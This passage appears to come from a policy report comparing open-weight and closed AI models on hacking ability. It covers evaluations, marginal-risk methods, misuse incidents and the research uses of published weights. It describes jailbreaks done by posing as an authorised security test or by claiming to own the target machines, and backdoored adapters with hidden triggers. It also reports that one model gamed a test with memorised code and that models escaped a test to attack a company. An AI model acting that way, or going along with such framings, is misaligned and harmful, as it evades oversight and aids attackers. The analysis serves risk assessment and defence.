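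An attacker might not need to restore them. On 8 December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the released model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with restricted access, at breaking into three simulated computer networks. Neither model completed the hardest of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

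Moonshot can still say that it met its aim, because Mythos 5 dates from June and AISI notes that Anthropic has a more capable model. But the aim concerns only how open models rank against closed ones, so it allows open models to get better at hacking as closed models do.

### Which dangers can each approach address?

Filtering is most promising against dangers that depend on specialised facts found in a small part of the training text, such as how to make a biological weapon. It seems to require removing a broad subject. Casper and colleagues report success with whole fields of science but not with some niche topics, perhaps because a model can infer the missing facts from neighbouring subjects. Removing a whole field makes the model less useful to virologists. They can put the papers they need into the prompt, but so can an attacker who has the right papers.

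Filtering is much less promising against bad tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic text from the training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to agree to help with a crime. If they are right, filtering would probably also do little about loss of control when the danger comes from a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend, though their experiments didn't test this. Filtering could still deprive such a model of particular knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen. Hacking would be more useful to a model trying to escape control, but the Kimi case suggests that hacking ability is hard to remove from a model that is good at programming.

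Unlearning and tamper-resistant training can target a narrower subject, and a developer can apply them without training a new model from scratch. Like the filters a bank might put around an open model, they are most useful when the person asking for dangerous help cannot change the weights. Circuit breaking could stop the bank's customers from getting help with weapons even if they paste in a scientific paper, though the bank would have to test the model again after any fine-tuning. The best of these methods have so far added only a few hundred fine-tuning steps to the work of someone who downloads the weights and tries to remove the safeguards.

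## How far do open models trail the best closed ones?

Most measurements from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones. Until an open model catches up, people who want the newest abilities have to get them from a company that can monitor their requests and close their accounts. Everyone else has that long to prepare for the same abilities to become available without those controls.

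To measure the lag, evaluators give open and closed models the same tasks, find the earliest closed model that did as well as the open one, and count the months between the two releases. The result depends partly on which dates they use. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, so the lag is eleven days longer if the count ends at publication. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, so it is debatable whether the count should start then.

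A lag in months can also shrink while the gap in ability stays the same. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed by four months on average, or 8 points on Epoch's index of general ability. This implies that closed models were gaining roughly 2 points a month. If they began gaining 4 points a month and open models stayed 8 points behind, the lag would fall to two months.

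### Putting many tests on one scale

CAISI, the US government's evaluator, combines results from many tests with a method that psychologists developed for exams. It assumes that each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the actual results. On CAISI's charts, an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher would solve it about 91% of the time.

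By this method, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, had about the same overall ability as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. Its hacking ability was close to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months. The individual test scores, given as percentages, show how much variation a single number can hide.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
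|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Security puzzles (CTF Archive Diamond) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
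| Building attacks on known flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

In mathematics all four models are near the maximum, so the test can't show which is best. The gap appears on harder tasks, and it may also depend on whether the developer could have seen the test. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Public test problems can end up in a model's training data, so a developer's own comparison on public tests is a poor guide to the lag.

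### AISI's hacking tests

The UK's AISI published its first analysis of how far open models trail closed ones in July 2026. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two open models it thought most likely to be the best at hacking.

The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a weak cipher. Eighteen need a technical background but little knowledge of security, eight would normally take an expert with more than ten years' experience, and the rest are in between. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

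The second test, "The Last Ones", was a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new.

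AISI concluded that open models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models from January to September 2025. It trusts its result from simulated networks less because it has fewer of them than narrow tasks. A model may also get stuck on a network because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step.

The open models were cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but someone could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Claude run. The extra runs would help with a task the model occasionally solves, but much less with one where it always stalls at the same step.

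AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes it easier than a well-protected real one. The most important limit is that GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded, in April. AISI said it could not predict from this result whether open models would repeat those jumps.

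### Kimi K3 and the last step of an attack

A week after Moonshot first offered Kimi K3, the British and American institutes jointly published a *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested the model on ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful exploit (a working attack on the flaw) it can. It earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to making the program run any code the attacker chooses.

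The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The gap was widest at the last stage, taking full control of V8, which the leading models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks and Kimi K3 on none. A total score can therefore understate how far an open model trails at the stage that matters most, since an attacker gains far more from controlling a program than from crashing it. In July, the lag at this stage could not be stated in months because neither of the top open models had reached it.

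On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access.

The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3 might have learned from the outputs of Claude, whose filters block advanced hacking. That would explain why it was weaker here than on general tests. The institutes switched off the filters around the American models to measure their full ability. A criminal with an ordinary account would face those filters, so the closed models' advantage over Kimi K3 would probably be smaller for him than the difference in scores.

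### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, three weeks after the Kimi K3 assessment. Axios reported that the company had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks while selected partners tested it.

Z.ai was the first Chinese lab, to the knowledge of a researcher at Concordia AI, to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying an open release, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Concordia had worked with Z.ai on the lab's risk framework, so it was not a detached observer. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusal training came with the download.

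In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding and confirming security flaws, slightly above the 83.8% Z.ai reported for Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5 at turning flaws into attacks. Baptista and Chen report that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, and completed 130 attack-building tasks in six hours, compared with 247 for Mythos 5.

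Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. On 17 September CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. Fasano and colleagues reported that 50 of GLM-5.3's 410 attempts to build an exploit succeeded in these tests, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The simple techniques that usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on.

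Anthropic's comparison of safeguards warrants caution because Anthropic competes with Z.ai, especially as it chose the attacks and knows its own defences well. Its comparison of ability is easier to believe because it had little commercial reason to admit that a free model had nearly caught up with one it had considered too dangerous for general release. Other results are also consistent with that comparison. In July, CAISI measured Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench at 57.2%, close to the 54.4% that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3.

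Japan's AI Safety Institute ran the same test and almost missed GLM-5.3's ability. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that GLM-5.3 first scored 0.61 out of 16, well below the older GLM-5.2. The institute found from its records that the model had never submitted its work for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute changed three settings that controlled whether the model reasoned before acting and could still see its earlier reasoning, the score rose to 8.34, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 reached the top level on eight tasks and could run code of its choosing in seven of them.

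Just four weeks earlier, the same institute had reported that advanced attack skills had spread to open models only to a limited extent. That report covered GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3 had been public for five weeks when the report came out. Evaluations take time, so a published figure for the lag often describes an open model that a better one has already replaced.

High scores can also overstate a model's ability. The security company Irregular examined how GLM-5.3 found flaws that testers had planted in public software. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. Irregular had seen this in closed models as well, but memorisation could still distort the measured lag. A model released later has had more time to learn from public write-ups of the flaws in a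 test, so it may seem to have caught up faster than it has. ExploitBench also tests V8 without the other barriers that protect a real browser, so full marks would not mean that a model could take over someone's computer.

### Three months or seven?

On building exploits, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview 143 days, or just under five months, after Anthropic announced it. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag for the same model using Epoch's broader index of hacking ability. Long attacks may account for some of the difference between the two estimates. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios that required planning a multi-stage attack, and the model completed three of them at least once. This was the best result Irregular had found for an open model, but closed models began producing similar results in December 2025, with GPT-5.2.

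| Source | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacking a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
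| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |

These figures show no clear trend. Epoch's estimate for general ability rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while AISI's estimate for hacking fell. Raschka's figure from December 2026 is the lowest, but it comes from a different analysis, so the lag may not have shrunk since May. The lag also depends on which open models someone is willing to use. By Raschka's count, it is nearly twice as long for a company that avoids Chinese models.

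Closed models' advantage on long attacks seems to have shrunk since the summer. In July, Kimi K3 usually got about halfway through the simulated network. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about five months after Mythos 5 and roughly matched it in AISI's December test. So open models repeated the jumps of April 2026 in well under a year.

### How much time do defenders have?

AISI treats the lag as preparation time. While only closed models have a new hacking ability, defenders with access to them can look for flaws in their own software and fix them. But a flaw stays dangerous until users have installed the fix, so the time to spare is

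lag − (time to find the flaw + time to write the fix + time to install it).

If the result is negative, the open model arrives first.

Project Glasswing was an attempt to use this time. Anthropic announced it with Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The company's researchers were most worried that the model could both turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those blocks into a complete attack (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). Anthropic therefore gave the model to selected organisations to use in securing important software.

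Defenders had 143 days until Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. If it takes 60 days to write and test a fix, and another 30 for most users to install it, a defender had to find the flaw within the first 53 days, by 30 May. A flaw found in mid-July would have stayed open until mid-October, by which time anyone with suitable hardware could have been running GLM-5.3 for six weeks. The time left to find a flaw depends heavily on the lag. A lag of 93 days would have left only three days, and a lag of seven months about four months.

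Fasano and colleagues say that Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 flaws, but fixing them has been much slower than finding them. In November 2026 Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review by the security company VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of these flaws were therefore marked as fixed more than two months after the weights of GLM-5.3 became public. The true share may be higher, because maintainers can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger, and companies may never have listed the flaws they found in their own products. But only a very large undercount would change the conclusion that most of these fixes came too late or had not come at all.

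A published fix can help attackers for a while because it shows them where the flaw was. ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit a flaw when given both the patch and the vulnerable program. A model that does well could help someone attack people who have not yet updated. Chmura expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws in widely used software to increase in the months after April.

Organisations that install updates slowly therefore have the least time, and many of them had no access to Mythos Preview. Papadatos, a critic of publishing models with dangerous abilities, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Z.ai's delay accounted for 14 of the 143 days, which was enough time for its partners to find flaws but probably not for many hospitals to install the fixes.

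A commentary in Lawfare concludes that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, because keeping such models from criminals is impossible. This may be too pessimistic about large models, which few people can run at home. But the commentary's advice to put more effort into security doesn't depend on that prediction. In the Glasswing example, cutting the time to write and install a fix from 90 days to 45 would give defenders as much extra time as lengthening the lag by 45 days, and the faster fixes would help again each time an open model catches up.

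## How much danger does one more open model add?

A powerful open model adds little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define the marginal risk of open models as how much these models increase harm from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. A model that repeats facts about viruses from Wikipedia has almost no marginal risk, even if its answers look alarming.

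Kapoor and colleagues' method for estimating marginal risk has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The analyst next looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, asks how easily society could defend itself against the increase, and states what remains uncertain. The table shows how they applied these steps in February 2024 to two kinds of misuse.

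| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, automate the search for flaws | Individuals and online groups make images of acquaintances or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers have long had automated tools for this | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping tools, and one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
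| Existing defences | Defenders run similar tools and pay outsiders to report flaws | Online platforms take down known images |
| Added risk | No known case of success with an open model | Vast numbers of images, some from models that users fine-tuned on a particular person |
| Ease of defending | Several approaches, including AI tools for defenders | Hard, because many of the models run on a phone or laptop |
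| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" rates the marginal risk of open models as low for finding software flaws and considerable for making fake sexual images of real people. The ratings differ largely because of the defences available. A company can use the same model as a hacker to find the flaws first, but access to the image generator doesn't help a woman whose face appears in a fake image.

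Several of the paper's authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. They also used the method to assess seven earlier studies that warned about open models, and found six incomplete because those studies skipped some steps or covered them only partly. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but doesn't by itself show that open models increased the risk.

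Their estimate for hacking is out of date. Anyone can now download GLM-5.3, so defenders can no longer count on having much better tools than attackers.

The result also depends heavily on what the open model is compared with. One that writes attack code adds a lot to what an attacker could do with a web search, less to what they could do with a weakly safeguarded closed model, and almost nothing to what they could do with an equally good open model. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that shared baselines are often difficult to establish. Zhang also wants developers to say in advance which attackers they are worried about, including their skills, money and time. A government laboratory might learn nothing from a model that would greatly help a biology student.

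### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made the most thorough published comparison of this kind before it released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers usually tested how often a released model refused unsafe requests, although a determined attacker would modify the model first. They therefore modified the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as an attacker would. They all worked for OpenAI, which had an interest in finding the model safe to release.

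They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could train gpt-oss further but could not build a similar model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without much loss of ability. They then trained one version in biology, with a web browser, and another in hacking.

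The team compared these versions with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

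Fine-tuning made even less difference in hacking. The model improved slightly on professional-level security puzzles, by less than the margin of error, and stayed behind o3. Neither model got through any of five simulated networks without hints. Removing refusals didn't help because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but defenders would probably notice them on a live system.

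OpenAI's safety policy defines a "High" level of danger, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach this level in biology, chemistry or hacking, even after fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release the model, but acknowledge that it might add a little to the biological abilities of open models.

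The comparison with other open models probably overstates the danger gpt-oss added, because the team fine-tuned only gpt-oss. The comparison with o3 may understate it. For biology, the team used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what someone might get by jailbreaking the public version or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. But a criminal using the public o3 would have to get past its safeguards repeatedly and could lose the account, while someone with the altered gpt-oss would face neither problem.

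The test also left out steps an attacker might take. OpenAI had filtered dangerous biology documents out of the original training data, and the team did not try adding them back. The team also used fairly simple agent software (programs that let a model use tools and work through a long task), and better software could make the same weights more dangerous after release.

Neither the OpenAI study by Wallace and colleagues nor the method of Kapoor and colleagues measures how much a release adds to the risk of loss of control. Kapoor and colleagues exclude AI takeover scenarios. Wallace and colleagues left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI's policy tracks, because they judged gpt-oss to be far from the High level and thought a little fine-tuning probably wouldn't change that.

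Zhang finds the biology results more alarming. On OpenAI's test of practical know-how that textbooks rarely contain, the best models, open and closed, came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. If several open models are already that good, knowing that another one is no better isn't very reassuring.

### Twenty small increases

Suppose every developer agrees to publish a model only if it adds no more than 2% to the existing risk. Once published, the model becomes part of the existing risk against which the next developer compares its own. If the risk starts at R, then after n releases it has grown to

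R × 1.02ⁿ.

After twenty releases the risk is about 49% higher, and after 35 it has roughly doubled, even though every developer followed the rule. Wallace and colleagues similarly warn that, under their own method, a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level of risk without a clear jump from any single release. They therefore want developers to consider absolute risk too.

Developers would also have trouble noticing such small steps. Some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error several points wide, so a slightly more dangerous model could easily look no more dangerous than its predecessor. If two companies have equally dangerous models, the first to publish adds nearly all of the danger. The second can then truthfully say that its release added little, even if it would have published first had it finished sooner.

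Open models have improved a great deal since gpt-oss. In August 2025, the fine-tuned gpt-oss could not get through any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a whole simulated network attack once in ten runs. The tests were different, so they don't measure progress exactly, but a developer that compared its model only with the previous open release would have missed most of the change.

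One reply is that developers should use a fixed baseline, such as the risk at the end of 2024, and count improvements in defence since then. Suppose defences reduce the risk by 1% between one release and the next. Each round then multiplies the risk by 1.02 × 0.99, and twenty rounds raise it by about 22% instead of 49%. If defences reduce it by 2% each time, the risk ends up slightly lower than it began. Many releases also add practically no risk because a better open model is already available.

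This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that more releases must mean more danger. But total risk can fall even if the releases did harm. If defences would have improved anyway, the risk would have been lower still without the open models. The only defences that count in a release's favour are those it made possible, such as fixes for flaws that defenders found with the model. They also count only once they are in place, and maintainers have been slow to fix many of the flaws that AI has already found.

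Tse and colleagues use limits that stay the same when another company publishes a model. Their framework has "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" that give earlier warning. They judge how much margin an open model needs by considering where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could cope. Better defences can therefore affect the margin, because they help society cope.

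A fixed limit could stop the twentieth release in the example above, but that would avoid only a 2% increase, since the other nineteen models would still be available. The twentieth developer could reasonably ask why it alone should have to withhold its model. Total risk therefore indicates whether there is a problem, and marginal risk indicates how much withholding one particular model would help. A limit does the most good if it takes effect early, while few dangerous models are available to download.

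### Sexual images of children

The clearest evidence of harm from open models concerns image generators. Casper noted in his conference talk that offenders prefer open models for making child sexual abuse images because these models can be run privately. Kapoor and colleagues warn that such images may overwhelm the police. They also describe incidents in which people used open models to make sexual images of others without consent, after getting around safeguards that a closed service could have enforced.

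Bengio and colleagues say that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images is well documented, but that there is still only limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms are.

Published weights clearly contribute to this misuse. They allow private use and fine-tuning without enforceable filters, which is what attracts offenders. But one more open image generator may now add little risk, because offenders can keep using the existing ones. Kapoor and colleagues expect this misuse to continue even if future models have robust safeguards. The marginal risk of a new model can therefore be low while the total harm from open models is high. To reduce that harm, Kapoor and colleagues recommend acting against people who distribute the images or the models fine-tuned to make them.

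### The attack on Taiwan's government

In August 2026 Taiwan's government confirmed that hackers had used AI agents against its agencies in July. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), a CNN report, says the agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 accounts and took about 2,500 personnel records in four days. The attack also extended to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. These details come from Dream, an Israeli AI security company that discovered the attack and has an interest in publicising such threats. The government said the affected agencies had successfully "handled" the attack, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026).

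Some headlines blamed open-source AI, which could give the impression that the hackers used an open-weight model. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* refers to eight open-source models, while CNN refers to up to eight agents. The parts known to be open source are Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, programs that let a language model, open or closed, plan and carry out tasks. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1646* names both programs but no language model.

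The hackers got past the model's safeguards by presenting the attack as an authorised security test, according to *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, an analysis by Tenable, which sells security products. This suggests that the model still had some refusal training, but it could have been either a closed model or an unaltered open one.

The agents used familiar methods. The weaknesses they exploited included passwords built from employee numbers and a system that accepted login tokens without checking their signatures, according to a security expert quoted by TechRadar. Skilled people could have exploited the same weaknesses, but more slowly. Tenable calls the attack near-autonomous rather than fully autonomous because people apparently still chose the targets and assembled the software. The marginal risk from AI in this case therefore came mostly from greater speed and scale, and it is unknown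 whether published weights contributed to it.

In another case, investigators do know which model was used. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a Chinese-speaking hacker's files after the hacker's AI agent accidentally exposed them on the internet. The hacker had combined Hermes Agent with a DeepSeek model. The agent failed to break into anything when it was left to choose its own targets and methods. The hacker used conventional methods to steal data from three organisations and run commands on 11 other systems.

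Although DeepSeek publishes its weights, this hacker used the model through DeepSeek's own service, so DeepSeek could have monitored the requests and closed the account, as the developer of a closed model could. The hacker had also set up tools from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI told Unit 42 that it had refused requests that broke its rules and disabled an account it linked to the campaign. Unit 42 concludes that the hacker probably settled on the most permissive model.

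So this case is mainly a lesson about lax hosting. If DeepSeek had been stricter, the published weights could have mattered, because the hacker might have found another company hosting the same model or rented machines to run it.

### More attacks, with the same methods

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." The resellers sell access to hosted models, which may include closed ones. The NCSC names both as ways attackers get a model but doesn't say how many use each.

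The agency also said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new abilities. But making existing attacks cheaper can still add a lot of harm. Suppose a criminal gang expects to earn $200 on average from attacking a small business. If each attempt takes $500 of a skilled person's time, the gang will leave small businesses alone. If an AI agent can make the attempt for $50, every poorly protected small business becomes worth attacking, even though the method is the same.

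Criminals were interested in open models well before September. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that soon after GLM-5.2 was released in June, hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could jailbreak it. These discussions are weak evidence of harm, and a security consultant who had followed them said that many of the AI-made attacks and malicious programs seen so far were not very good.

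Figures on security flaws are mixed. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November the NCSC's chief said software companies were fixing flaws in unprecedented numbers, though experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The French technology site Clubic reported later that month that over 100,000 flaws had come to light in 2026, more than twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck put the share that attackers exploit at about 1.4%, roughly the same as before.

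Even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays steady, the number they exploit rises as the total grows. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 of the smaller 2025 total. The steady share is evidence against the fear that AI would let attackers exploit nearly every flaw it found. But it combines all attackers and all models, and most of the period came before the release of GLM-5.3, so it provides little evidence about the effect of the most capable open models.

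### Misuse of closed models

Some of the best-documented cases of AI-assisted hacking involve closed models. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reports that, starting in September 2025, a group Anthropic believes to be Chinese state-sponsored used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* says the group's software split the attack into small technical tasks and assigned them to several copies of Claude. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says this method had since spread to every type of attacker the company investigated, and that publicly available agent software now provides much of what the group had to build itself.

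Talos, Cisco's threat research team, studied records left by criminals who had used AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. The tools' safeguards gave little protection, and criminals could often get past them by claiming to own the computers involved. In one case, a model helped someone build software for knocking websites offline, and its first objections came only after it had supplied the basic program. By then the person apparently controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions to use in attacks.

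These cases weaken the argument for keeping weights private, because a closed model adds less safety if its safeguards are easy to get past. But they don't show that open and closed models are equally dangerous. Talos also saw a criminal give up on a model that refused and turn to an "uncensored" one, which did what the criminal asked. Talos doesn't say whether this was an altered open model, though it most likely was. If so, without such models the refusal would have stopped the criminal, at least for a while.

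### Tracing harm to published weights

To attribute an attack to open release, investigators would need to know that the attacker used an open-weight model and benefited from the developer's lack of control over the weights. They would also need reason to think the attacker could not have got similar help from a closed model. The evidence on sexual images of children comes closest to meeting these conditions. In the Taiwan case, investigators have not publicly identified the model. The hacker that Unit 42 studied used an open-weight model, but through a service whose owner could have intervened. The NCSC's account makes it likely that open models contributed to the rise in attacks since September, but it does not establish how much they contributed.

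The known cases probably also understate the role of open models. Anthropic can find misuse of Claude in its own records, and Talos looked mainly at logs from hosted tools. Misuse of a private copy of an open model may come to light only if investigators obtain the attacker's machine. Counting published cases would therefore make closed models look more dangerous, relative to open ones, than they are.

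Even a victim with full records of an attack may be unable to tell what kind of model was behind it. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Hugging Face's first account of its break-in. At that point the company did not know which model had powered the attack and considered a jailbroken hosted model one possibility. The attack turned out to come from OpenAI models that had broken out of a test. Better estimates of the harm from open release will require incident reports that identify the model, how the attacker got access to it and whether anyone had altered it.

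## How can open release improve safety?

Publishing a model's weights removes some protections, but it can also make AI safer. Outsiders can study and test a published model as they like, and organisations can use it for defence without a provider's permission. Open models may also stop a few companies or governments from keeping the most powerful AI to themselves. Some people who make this case have money at stake. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity" when he promoted an industry letter in July 2026, according to Tech Policy Press. Artzi (2026) complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides was keeping the debate shallow.

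Publishing a model may not be the only way to get these benefits. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked whether developers could provide each benefit with less risk, for example by giving vetted researchers access or releasing a model in stages. They concluded that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first.

### Research that needs the weights

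A researcher who uses a hosted model sees its answers and sometimes the probabilities behind them. According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), companies don't explain how they calculate these probabilities, which can also vary from one run to the next. A researcher with the weights can calculate them directly. They can also record the activity inside the network, change part of it and see how the answers change. Much of interpretability, the study of how models work internally, depends on this.

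Some studies examine the weights directly. People often customize a model by adding a small file of extra weights, called an adapter. An attacker can publish an adapter with a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger could question a hosted model for months without activating the backdoor. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes work from the same year by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, who detected poisoned adapters from statistical patterns in the weights, without running the adapters.

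*The Safety Gap Toolkit* also relied on open weights to find that removing safeguards exposes more dangerous ability in larger models. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues had to strip the safeguards from the models they tested, which the provider of a hosted model would have good reason to block.

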